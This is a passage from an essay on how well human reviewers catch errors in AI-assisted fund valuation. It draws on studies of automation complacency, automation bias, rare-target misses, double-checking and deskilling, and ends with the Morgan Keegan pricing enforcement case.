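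Both universities describe the product only as AI-based accounting software and do not name the underlying model. The surveys ended in March 2025, and a current model would probably miscategorise fewer transactions. Junior staff might still be no better at spotting the remaining mistakes, because they had difficulty judging when to doubt the software.

### People correcting software in other fields

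Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the medical note. The doctor then reads and signs the note, much as a NAV reviewer reads and accepts a drafted explanation. *One note in three* (2026), a study of errors in three such products, cites a vendor's preprint in which clinicians working without help found errors in 6.2% of notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes.

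If the automated reviewer was always right and caught every error the clinicians caught, then the clinicians noticed about a quarter of the faulty notes. Neither condition is certain. The vendor has an interest in showing that people miss a lot, and some of the additional findings may be false alarms or too small to matter. I would not use the 25% figure to plan a valuation desk. But a fluent draft that is mostly right is hard to check, and nothing in this result suggests that professional training is enough to catch its errors.

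People also check less closely when a wrong answer looks plausible. Ferman and Finamor (2025) tested this with candidates for research jobs at a large international economic organisation. The candidates did a coding task in which a simple mistake led, at random, to either an expected or an unexpected result. They were almost 20% more likely to find the mistake when the result was unexpected. The experiment did not involve AI, so better models would not change this finding.

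An error in an exception is easier to catch at first because the software has flagged the item as odd. That advantage can disappear quickly once someone offers an explanation. A 900% rise in a share price is surprising until somebody mentions the one-for-ten share consolidation, after which the reviewer expects it. Errors that keep a fund close to its benchmark never look odd.

Studies of AI checking tools often don't measure how well people review the output. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (2025) evaluated about 7,000 checks that a large language model made on 200 applications, and found that 76% of them, on average, needed no human intervention. That figure includes wrong checks that the researchers thought an evaluator would spot at once, such as those with a misplaced digit. It therefore rests on an untested assumption that people notice obvious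 mistakes. The paper also uses "false positive" for an error that the system missed, though many people would take it to mean a false alarm. OnCorps mixes up the terms for missed errors and false alarms too, so a firm comparing vendors should ask each one how it defines them.

### Searching a spreadsheet for planted errors

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (1999), Raymond Panko measured error detection in a task that resembles accounting. He asked 60 students to inspect a spreadsheet in which he had planted errors, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%.

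NAV reviewers could do better or worse than Panko's students. The students were not professionals and had to search the whole spreadsheet, whereas an exception tells the reviewer where to look. But the students knew their task was to find errors, while a NAV reviewer spends most of the evening on items that turn out to be fine, and detection tends to fall in those conditions. The hypothetical desk in the earlier examples found 80% of the six wrong prices in its queue, or 4.8 a day. At 63% it would find 3.8. Until a firm has measured its own rate, it would be prudent to assume one closer to 63%.

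### Why two signatures do not multiply

Firms often answer a worrying detection rate by adding a second reviewer. The benefit depends on a simple formula:

share missed by both = share the first misses × share of those errors that the second also misses

Suppose each reviewer alone finds 70% of errors. If the second reviewer's chance of finding an error does not depend on whether the first found it, both miss 30% × 30%, or 9%, of errors. If the second reviewer just follows the first, they find almost none of what the first missed, and the pair still misses close to 30%. The first row of the table shows the independent case, and the other two rows use invented figures.

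| How the second reviewer works | Finds, of the errors the first missed | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 70% | 9% |
| From partly the same evidence | 35% | 19.5% |
| By reading the first reviewer's note and agreeing | 5% | 28.5% |

Even two reviewers who work separately will rarely miss as few as 9% of errors, because some errors are harder for everybody. Suppose half the errors are easy and each reviewer finds 90% of them, while the other half are hard and each reviewer finds 50%. Each reviewer still finds 70% overall. Together they miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones, or 13% overall, and nearly all the errors they miss are hard.

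Panko's groups show the same shortfall. Three people working independently, each finding 63% of errors, should find 95% between them, but his groups found 83%. Some of the planted errors were presumably hard for all three members to find. Groups can also talk a member out of a correct finding.

Hospitals provide the best evidence on how double-checking works in daily practice. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. In *Associations Between Double-Checking and Medication Administration Errors*, Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses, but only 36, or 1%, got an independent one. For 3,296, the first nurse had already shared information that could influence the second, which the researchers call a primed check. The remaining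 231 had no double-check.

Errors were not significantly less common after a primed check than after a check by a single nurse. Thirty-six independent checks are far too few to show whether such checks work, but the study does show that a rule requiring two people produced almost no independent checking, even where a mistake could harm a child. Nurses sometimes double-checked a dose when no rule required it, perhaps because something about the dose had worried them, and errors were less common in those cases. The study was observational, so the nurses who skipped a required check may have differed from the others or had simpler doses to give.

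NAV approval is probably closer to the primed check than to the independent one. The approver has a deadline and opens the exception to find "Price confirmed with second vendor" and a colleague's initials. Even if the approver starts from other evidence, the desk should not count on the 9%. A second AI model should also be given different evidence, because its agreement adds little if it uses the same feed and notice as the first.

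### Whether a person and an AI do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

People and AI working together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The losses were concentrated in tasks where people had to choose between options, as a NAV reviewer does when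 accepting or rejecting an exception.

An invented example shows how a careful reviewer can add more errors than they fix. Software recommends a decision on each of 240 exceptions and is wrong on 4. The reviewer catches 70% of the wrong recommendations, which fixes 2.8 errors on average, but also overturns 1% of the 236 right ones, which adds 2.4. This leaves 3.6 errors instead of 4. If the software improves and is wrong on only 1 of the 240, the same reviewer fixes 0.7 errors and adds 2.4, which leaves 2.7 errors instead of 1.

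| | Software wrong on 4 | Software wrong on 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors without review | 4 | 1 |
| Fixed by the reviewer | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Added by the reviewer | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Errors after review | 3.6 | 2.7 |

The second column applies only if reviewers can change a correct figure on a hunch. If they must escalate doubts, and nobody may enter a new figure without a source document, a mistaken objection wastes time but usually leaves the NAV correct. The meta-analysis also compares average performance, but some errors lose a fund more money than others, so catching one badly wrong holding can justify many minutes spent on mistaken objections.

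Gies College of Business (2026) describes two experiments in which auditors received specialists' advice that was based on AI-generated content. When the auditors felt that AI threatened the adequacy of their skills, they defensively discounted high-quality advice. A reviewer told to be more sceptical may overreact in the same way and raise false objections that take up the desk's time.

Later work partly softens the 2024 meta-analysis's finding. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025), a study with a large European savings bank, compared investment advice from an AI system alone with advice that a banker and the AI produced together. The results ran contrary to concerns that bankers would override the AI inefficiently. But giving investment advice is very different from checking a price, and avoiding harm is a lower standard than catching errors. Choi and Xie's pilot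 found that people did better with AI than without it, which is compatible with the meta-analysis. To revise the meta-analysis's main result, a study would have to compare people using AI with the AI alone.

The experiments in the meta-analysis date from January 2020 to June 2023, so most of the systems in them are much weaker than current ones, and many were built for a single task. Stronger systems could change the result in either direction. They will beat people at more tasks, and adding a person lowered performance on tasks where the system was already better. They may also be better at explaining what they are unsure of, which would help people decide when to step in.

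*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) comes much closer to the work of a NAV desk, although it tested AI agents, not people. It gave them 130 tasks written by professionals in finance and healthcare. In one, a colleague asks whether anything should stop a new client's first fund reports from going out that day. Somebody has copied ten share prices by hand from Bloomberg screens. For one company, the screen shows 261.2 South African cents but the books record 261.2 rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears as $26m.

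The model GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing exceptions in the same set of files, which together understated the fund by $132,000, and recommended holding the reports. It said it had found nothing else to block the release, but it left a $25.7m overstatement in place. A person comparing the price in the books with the price on the screen could easily make the same mistake, because the digits match. A reviewer who received the AI's memo would have good reason to trust the rest of it, because the two findings were genuine and the recommendation was sensible.

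GPT-5.6 Sol passed 5.5% of its attempts at finance tasks. Two newer models had pass rates about four times as high, 23.9% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 21.5% for GPT-6 Astra, so the next system given this task might well catch the error. These pass rates don't measure how often a model detects errors, because an attempt passes only if it meets every item on a list that typically has more than 50. Claude Opus 5.5 met at least 90% of the items in 58.3% of its finance attempts. The agents also had no web access, which a person could have used to look up the share price. Finley and colleagues report no results for human professionals on the same tasks, so the test doesn't show whether people should check the software or the software should check people.

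### An 80% that nobody measured

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates how American states could check food-assistance payments before making them. A language model flags possible errors in each case file, and an experienced staff member reviews the flags. In the simulation, staff correct 80% of the real errors they review.

Chohlas-Wood states that the 80% figure for reviewers is an assumption, chosen as plausible, and tests higher and lower values. The simulation involved no real reviewers, and its AI system is hypothetical. It also assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors it could in principle detect, so even reviewing every flag would correct only 64% of those errors.

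Applying the figure to a NAV desk raises another problem. In the simulation, 80% of flags point to real errors, compared with 6 of 240, or 1 in 40, on the invented desk. People who find an error behind four out of five flags have good reason to check the next one properly. The simulation's detection rate also stays the same however many flags there are, whereas a NAV desk has to find out what happens to its own rate on a busy day.

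The study's main result is that review guided by risk scores alone costs about seven times as much as review that also uses AI flags. That partly follows from the other inputs. In the simulation, checking a flag takes 5 minutes and succeeds 80% of the time, while searching one part of a case without a flag takes 10 minutes and succeeds 50% of the time. Review with flags remains cheaper under a wide range of other assumptions, so the simulation is useful for deciding which tools to try. The 80% used for the invented NAV desk is no better supported than the study's, and a firm should replace it with its own figure when it has one.

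### Where a reviewer adds most

The case for review is strongest when the reviewer knows something the software does not. This is the most likely reason for a person to outperform the AI on a particular exception, and the meta-analysis found gains where people did better than the AI. On a NAV desk, the reviewer might have heard about a late trade by phone from the manager, know of a fee change agreed in a side letter, or remember that this custodian always processes consolidations a day late. A reviewer who sees only the flagged number, the model's explanation and the sources the model chose has no such advantage. It makes sense to give reviewers access to the manager's emails and the fund's contracts, even if the software works without them.

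How well review works also depends on whether a record can settle the question. A reviewer can check the share consolidation against the company's notice, the duplicate dividend against the bank statement, and the price in South African cents against the currency code on the screen. A reviewer who opens the right record will almost always find the error, so most misses on these items come from not looking or from looking at the wrong record. No record can settle whether a single broker's quote for a rarely traded bond is right. Two careful reviewers can disagree about it, so a desk should not expect a second opinion on the quote to be as reliable as a second check of a share count.

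Reviewers need enough time for the check they are asked to do. Chohlas-Wood cites a state where experienced caseworkers needed just under 5 minutes per case to look only for income errors, and about 7.5 minutes for a broader review. These are among the few real timings available, but a NAV desk can collect its own in an afternoon. Suppose that testing the price, the quantity and the event behind them takes 6 minutes. The hypothetical desk has 12 hours for 240 exceptions, so it can fully check only 120. It is better to choose those 120 by their possible effect on the NAV than to check all 240 partially.

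Feedback is the condition that NAV desks are most likely to lack. A reviewer who wrongly accepts a break as a timing difference may find out the next day, when the break is still there. But a reviewer who wrongly accepts a bond price may not find out until the fund sells the bond a year later, and by then nobody will connect the loss with the decision. When reviewers find an error in AI-assisted work, Ocorian wants the firm to find out how it arose, look for its effects elsewhere and consider whether to review differently in future. The firm should also tell the person who cleared the item what it found, and show them the record that would have revealed the mistake.

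## Why reviewers check less when automation is usually right

On the invented desk, a reviewer who accepted all 240 exceptions without reading them would make the right decision on 234. The reviewer would notice the time saved that same evening, but the six mistakes might go unnoticed for months, or forever.

Researchers have found four separate reasons why people check less in conditions like these. They are busy with other work, they see errors so rarely that they stop expecting them, they learn to dismiss alarms after repeated false ones, and they are swayed by an answer they have already been given. A manager who sees only the missed errors may blame carelessness and choose the wrong remedy. Over time, reviewers may also lose the skills they need for checking. The evidence comes from flight simulators, hospitals and audit firms, not from NAV reviewers.

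### Other work takes their attention

Automation complacency means monitoring an automated system less closely than its failures warrant. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) presented the first experimental evidence that it affects performance. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions on a PC-based flight simulation. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. For some participants the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes.

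After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability changed. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability was constant.

The researchers compared automation that performed steadily with automation whose performance varied, which is slightly different from comparing good automation with bad. A price feed that behaves the same way every night for six months gives reviewers no reminder that it can fail. The result also suggests that a reviewer's other duties contribute to missed errors. Someone who clears exceptions while chasing late files and answering the manager's emails is doing several tasks at once, as the participants were when they missed the failures.

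The experiment lasted two hours and put no real aircraft at risk, so it is weak evidence about professionals. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the later studies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. A firm therefore should not assume that ten years of experience will protect a reviewer from complacency.

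A cockpit warning light can come and go while the pilot is looking elsewhere, but an exception at a NAV desk stays on the screen until somebody clears it. To overlook it, a reviewer has to click "accept" without examining it. Complacency in the original sense probably does more damage in work that no exception prompts, such as noticing that a vendor's feed has raised no exceptions for three days.

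### Errors become too rare to expect

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even without automation or a time limit. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

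The best evidence that this happens to professionals at work comes from breast cancer screening. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an American hospital over nine months. The researchers gave the cases fictitious names and records, and none of the radiologists reported recognising one as a test. Because the cases arrived slowly, the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Nine months after the last case, six of the radiologists read all 100 in one sitting of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

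The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their ordinary work and 12% of the same cancers in the sitting where half of the cases had cancer. The 15 cancers missed in ordinary work were visible to people with the same training. All six readers in that sitting found seven of them, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

The two conditions differed in setting as well as in how common cancer was, since one was a clinic and the other a laboratory exercise. Evans and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that a cleaner test is impossible because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer. They argue that people should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. That is a fair argument, but people in the laboratory also worked without interruptions and had been told that there was something to find.

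The rarity of errors seems to affect reviewers mainly by making them stop looking sooner and want more evidence before they raise a concern. Wanting more evidence is partly sensible. Suppose a reviewer sees a sign that is ten times as likely to appear when a price is wrong as when it is right. If half of the flagged prices are wrong, the sign makes an error 91% likely. If one in 40 is wrong, as on the invented desk, the same sign makes an error only 20% likely. A reviewer who then thinks "it's probably fine" is right four times out of five, but nobody should release a NAV with a one-in-five chance of a wrong price in it.

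One in 40 exceptions on the invented desk is a real error. Errors are more common there than cancers were in the radiologists' work because the software has already removed most of the correct prices. But reviewers have to recognise many kinds of error, and each kind is much rarer than errors as a whole. The desk clears about 60,000 exceptions in a year of 250 days, and about 1,500 of them are real errors. If 15 of those errors are unbooked share consolidations, a reviewer sees one in about every 4,000 exceptions.

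*Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports on players of a baggage-screening game who had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item. Thirty of these appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted them 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. This was a game, and the players may not have learned what the rarest items looked like. A junior reviewer who has never seen a share consolidation has the same difficulty recognizing one.

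Some researchers have questioned how general the effect is. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people who rarely see a target start answering too fast, but catch many of their own mistakes if they can correct their last answer. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes a medical image task in which even novices did not miss targets more often when they were rare, possibly because the task was easy.

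Both findings fit exception review quite well. Some clearances are little more than hasty clicks, and a chance to reopen them before release should help with those. An error that is obvious once the right record is open, such as two entries for one dividend, may resemble the easy task. But the effect also appeared in mammography, which is neither easy nor a matter of quick clicks. The introduction to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites the same effect in trained airport screeners and describes it as stubborn. Ambiguous NAV exceptions, like the bond with a single broker's quote, are probably the most exposed to it.

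The mammography study is also the best evidence on professional liability. The radiologists had 5 to 30 years of experience, were answerable for their readings and believed the patients were real, but they still missed 30%. On a NAV desk, the administrator is usually the one liable to the client, and the individual reviewer has less at stake than a doctor. Liability may make reviewers more careful, but I don't expect it to cancel the effect.

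### False alarms teach people to dismiss alarms

Unlike the radiologists in that study, who read images nobody had flagged, a NAV reviewer looks at items that software has already flagged as suspicious. The reviewer's trust in those flags therefore matters too.

Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020), in *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, tested this with practising auditors by varying how often an analytic tool's red flags in a client's accounts turned out to be false. The auditors were less sceptical about the red flags when the false alarm rate was higher. Consistently rewarding auditors for scepticism made them more sceptical, but not when the false alarm rate was high and further investigation was less likely to find a misstatement. The paper's abstract does not give the size of either effect, so a NAV desk can't use it to judge how many false alarms are too many.

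Of the four lines of evidence, this one involves the work most like exception review. The participants were qualified people deciding whether to spend more time on an odd figure in a set of accounts. Fund reviewers face an evening deadline that auditors in an experiment don't, which should make their checking worse than the auditors'. But reviewers can often settle an exception in a few minutes, while an auditor's follow-up can take days, which should make their checking better.

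The hypothetical desk has 39 false alarms for each real error, and the tighter 3% tolerance would raise that to 99. Even a fully alert reviewer who has just cleared 30 false alarms in a row has reason to doubt the next flag.

Reviewers may have less reason to check less than they think. Suppose a reviewer has cleared 200 stale-price exceptions without finding an error. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ 200, or 1.5%. The record is also evidence only if the reviewer examined the 200 cases. If they accepted each price because the broker repeated it, nobody knows how many of the alarms were false. The desk's records then count every missed error as a false alarm, which makes the check look useless and the next reviewer even quicker to dismiss its alarms.

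The consequences of a wrong decision also encourage reviewers to check less. If a reviewer holds a NAV for 40 minutes over a price that turns out to be right, the desk runs late and everyone knows who made the decision, whereas wrongly accepting a price usually causes no visible trouble that day. NC State quotes Joe Brazel, who co-authored the false-alarm experiment, as saying that auditors can be "punished professionally" for reasonable scepticism that takes time and finds nothing. His team tested whether rewarding such scepticism would help, beginning with 112 practising auditors who had three to five years of experience. Rewards could make auditors more likely to follow up red flags, but they could also backfire.

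### The answer is already on the screen

Automation bias means following an automated suggestion despite contrary evidence, or failing to act on evidence because no automated alert prompted it. For example, a reviewer might accept "late dividend" as an explanation although the bank statement shows that the money has arrived, or might know that a fund's fee has changed but do nothing because the system raised no exception. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects experts and teams as well as novices, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

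The clearest figures again come from radiology. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into standard categories of suspicion, and showed them a suggestion for each one that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
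|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right. It made a large difference when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced radiologists were then wrong more than half of the time. The categories involve fine judgments, so a fund reviewer who can look up a share count should resist a wrong suggestion better than the radiologists did, though one who has to estimate the value of an illiquid bond may not.

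In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, along with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice had no planted errors. Both groups got the same advice on the other three cases, so the gap on the cases with planted errors was presumably larger than 12 points.

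The study is small and used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. But the researchers planted the errors themselves, so the result shows how doctors respond to a wrong answer in fluent prose, and a better model would not necessarily change that. A current model would give bad advice less often, so if anything its readers would get less practice at doubting it.

The effort of disagreeing also affects how carefully people check. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. People who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who liked it, and attitude to AI predicted performance better than any demographic characteristic. The participants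 were not reviewing accounts and faced no liability, so the effects could be larger or smaller on a NAV desk.

The result about effort is still worrying, because most exception screens make it harder to correct an item than to accept it. The reviewer can accept an item with one click, but to correct it they have to find a source document, enter the new figure, run the checks again and explain what they did. With 3 minutes for each exception, a reviewer who suspects an error knows that correcting it may use up the time for the next five.

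Suggestions can also improve decisions. The people given AI help in Choi and Xie's pilot categorised transactions more accurately, and the radiologists did well whenever the suggestion was right. If the drafted explanation is correct 98% of the time, a reviewer who always follows it will make fewer wrong decisions than most people would make alone, but will also accept the wrong 2%, which the review exists to catch.

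### When checking less is the right decision

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to inferring complacency from missed failures. They pointed out that a person with many things to watch has to divide their attention. The best strategy is to look often at whatever fails often or does great harm, and seldom at whatever hardly ever fails. Someone who follows this strategy perfectly will still miss some failures that happen while they are rightly looking elsewhere. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often a person should have looked and then show that they looked less often.

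This is a good argument, and it weakens the flight simulation's published conclusion, which rests on detections. It also applies to the invented desk, which has time to fully check only half of its exceptions, so reviewers will examine some of them lightly whatever the procedures require.

The argument also gives a way to tell which ones:

value of a check = chance that the item is wrong × chance that the check finds the error × loss avoided

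Suppose a full check finds 80% of errors and takes a reviewer 6 minutes, which costs €6 at €60 an hour. Suppose also that investors redeem €5m from the €500m fund that day. The loss is the extra money they would take out if the price were too high. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Exception | Chance it is wrong | Loss if released | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% rise in a holding that makes up 0.25% of the fund | 1 in 40 | €500 | €10 |
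| The same, for a type of exception that is almost never wrong | 1 in 400 | €500 | €1 |
| 900% rise in a holding that makes up 1% of the fund | 1 in 40 | €450,000 | €9,000 |
| The same, if such rises are almost never wrong | 1 in 1,000 | €450,000 | €360 |

A reviewer can sensibly skip the exception in the second row, but skipping the 900% rise is neglect even if 999 out of 1,000 such rises are right. The calculation understates the losses because it covers only one day and omits the cost of correcting a published NAV, but more careful figures would not change the ranking.

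This only partly excuses a reviewer who checks less. The reviewer saves the 6 minutes, but the fund's investors bear the loss if the price is wrong, so a choice that is sensible for the reviewer can be bad for them. A reviewer who stops examining one kind of exception also stops learning how often it is wrong, and will go on using last year's error rate after the vendor has changed its methods. And the firm has usually told its clients that people review every exception. If reviewers examine only half, the sign-offs on the rest are untrue, even if the firm chose the right half to examine.

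Sensible sampling should therefore be distinguishable from neglect. Reviewers should spend more time and use more evidence on items with a larger possible effect on the NAV. They should look harder after a change, such as a new feed or asset type, or after an error gets through. They should also be able to name in advance the exceptions that will get only a light look, and the log should record those as unexamined. A reviewer who gives every item 20 seconds, or shortens checks only because the cut-off is near, is not sampling sensibly.

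In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system with the help of an automated diagnosis tool. They compared the readings each student opened before accepting a diagnosis with the readings needed to verify it. The students generally opened fewer than they needed, which is direct evidence of incomplete checking, whether or not anyone missed a fault. Students in a simulation are very different from fund valuation reviewers, but the same method can be used in fund valuation because a NAV system can record which documents a reviewer opened.

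Even complete checking can fail for reasons unrelated to complacency. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that complacency often seems to explain errors made with automation when the real cause is how people reason under uncertainty. How well someone uses the computer's help depends on the case, their skill and the design of the tool. A reviewer who spends 5 minutes confirming the price of €50.00 with two vendors is already attentive, so telling them to pay more attention would not help. They checked the wrong record, possibly because the screen shows the price and hides the share count.

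### Skills that people stop using

A reviewer who wants to check properly also has to know how. Critics of automation now most often cite a study of colonoscopy on this point, a procedure in which a doctor searches the bowel for growths called adenomas that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen in real time.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres before and after they began to use AI routinely. The study compared only colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4%). In the three months after, when they used AI for some patients but not others, they found at least one in 145 of the 648 done without it (22.4%),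 a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall, but other factors might. The study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software. The patients before and after were different, and nobody knows how many of them had adenomas to find. Critics also pointed to the workload. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 over periods of equal length, and doctors find fewer adenomas when they are tired.

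Three months is also a very short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen, and searched less actively on days when no mark would come. That change of habit should be easier to reverse, but the study can't distinguish it from a loss of skill. I would treat the result as a credible warning, but the study needs repeating with a proper comparison group.

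The risk for fund accountants is different, and possibly greater, because the endoscopists still carried out every examination themselves. An accountant on an automated desk no longer books trades, applies corporate actions or works out accruals, the tasks that teach people how a NAV goes wrong. Booking a few share consolidations by hand, for example, teaches an accountant that the price and the share count have to change together, whereas clearing exceptions only shows them a price jump and a note explaining it.

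Some manual work taught nothing. The accountants LeKhac and colleagues described spent much of their time comparing printed reports by eye, a skill nobody needs to preserve. The ability to rebuild a figure from its source documents is worth keeping, because a reviewer uses it whenever an explanation looks wrong and the whole desk needs it when the accounting system fails.

Experienced accountants in Choi and Xie's study were better at judging when to step in. Most of them presumably learned their trade before the software arrived. If the software now does the work that taught them, the next accountants to reach ten years' experience may not have the same judgment. No study has tested this yet, and doing so would take years.

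People also seem to do less with a test that somebody else designed. In an experiment by Li, Brazel and colleagues, reported in *Inheriting vs. Developing Audit Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism*, auditors who had inherited a data test were less likely to follow up the red flag for fraud it produced than auditors who had helped develop it. The researchers attribute this to a weaker sense of ownership. A memo explaining the inherited test helped, but only 34% of auditors who received it followed up, according to AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*. Nearly every NAV reviewer works with inherited tests, since a vendor or a central team wrote the rules and chose the tolerances.

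None of these studies tracked financial reviewers for months to measure whether they caught fewer errors over time. The mammography study lasted long enough, but each radiologist saw only about eight of the planted cases, too few to reveal a trend. The colonoscopy study compared two three-month periods and did not cover later months. The experiments show that people check less within minutes or hours of working with steady automation, and that professionals at work miss many rare errors. They don't show whether reviewers' care levels off somewhat lower or keeps declining, and a firm can find that out only by testing its own reviewers repeatedly.

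## Cases in which sign-off did not stop the error

The experiments on complacency concern people who did not look closely enough. But in two of the four cases described here, staff had evidence that the values were wrong, and the wrong values went out anyway.

Three of the four cases involve funds. The fourth concerns payment monitoring at a bank, which produces no NAV but where people clear a similar queue of alerts. Much of the evidence comes from regulators. A settled order, which states a regulator's findings, is firmer evidence than a complaint, which states allegations the regulator would have to prove in court.

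### Morgan Keegan: accountants who took the manager's prices

In 2007 the fund accounting department of Morgan Keegan, a brokerage firm in Memphis, calculated the NAVs of five funds that held securities backed by subprime mortgages. The funds had told investors that a valuation committee would set fair values for such securities under the funds' procedures. The accountants were supposed to check the prices against month-end quotes from outside brokers, and the funds' directors were supposed to receive notes explaining the values.

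In 2010 the SEC's enforcement staff alleged that the portfolio manager, James Kelsoe, had his assistant send the accountants about 262 "price adjustments" between January and July 2007, nearly two per working day. The staff also alleged that the accountants routinely entered these adjustments, which came without supporting documents, in the spreadsheet that produced the NAVs, and that Kelsoe routinely told the accountants to ignore the month-end quotes.

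The order that settled the case confirmed the main points, finding that Kelsoe's adjustments were arbitrary, ignored lower values from outside brokers and often had no reasonable basis (SEC, *Morgan Keegan to Pay $200 Million to Settle Fraud Charges*, 2011).

Some of the mark-downs were planned. When a broker's price came in far below the fund's, the accountants followed Kelsoe's instructions and lowered the recorded price in steps over several days. Automated checks can miss this. Suppose a fund records a bond at 90 when it is worth 60, and the accountants take off 3 points a day for ten days. The largest daily fall is 4.8%, so a check that flags daily price changes above 5% never flags the bond. If the bond makes up 2% of the fund at its correct price, the NAV starts out 1% too high and stays at least 0.5% too high through the fifth day of the mark-down.

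The outside prices were also less independent than they looked. The order found that Kelsoe influenced at least one broker to give the funds higher interim prices than it had first intended, and sometimes to give none. Mondaq's *SEC Brings Enforcement Action Against Mutual Fund Directors* describes the SEC's allegation that the accountants typically left a security at its purchase cost unless a sale or a broker's opinion differed by more than 5%. Under that rule, withholding a price was especially effective because a missing opinion left the old value in place and did not prompt anyone to ask why.

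An accountant who wanted to object had few people to turn to. The head of fund accounting reported to the firm's controller, Joseph Weller, according to the SEC's order. Weller also sat on the valuation committee. SEC Actions' *SEC and Morgan Keegan Settle Action Tied to Market Crisis* summarises the finding that he knew the firm was not following the valuation policies, or was reckless in not knowing. Morgan Keegan was the sole distributor of the open-end funds among the five, so a lower NAV would have hurt its sales.

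The SEC found that the directors never received the explanatory notes and never asked for them. The directors settled on narrower grounds than the SEC had first alleged. According to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Settles with Fund Directors for Failure to Satisfy Valuation Responsibilities* (2013), the SEC had also made allegations under the rule that open-end funds must deal at their current NAV, but the final order made no finding on them.

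An SEC examination uncovered the problem. Morgan Keegan and the funds' manager, Morgan Asset Management, agreed to pay $200m for investors, half to the SEC and half into a state fund. The firms also had to stay out of fair valuation of funds' holdings for three years. Kelsoe agreed to pay $500,000 and be barred from the securities industry, and Weller agreed to pay $50,000.

A second approver who checked only that the accountants had entered each adjustment correctly would have found nothing wrong. To stop the error, the approver needed to ask for the evidence behind the adjustment and be able to reject the adjustment if none came. The SEC's later fair-value rule, Rule 2a-5, would now bar a portfolio manager from determining values in this way, but it still depends on an accountant being willing to send the instruction back.

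### Infinity Q: an independent price that the manager controlled

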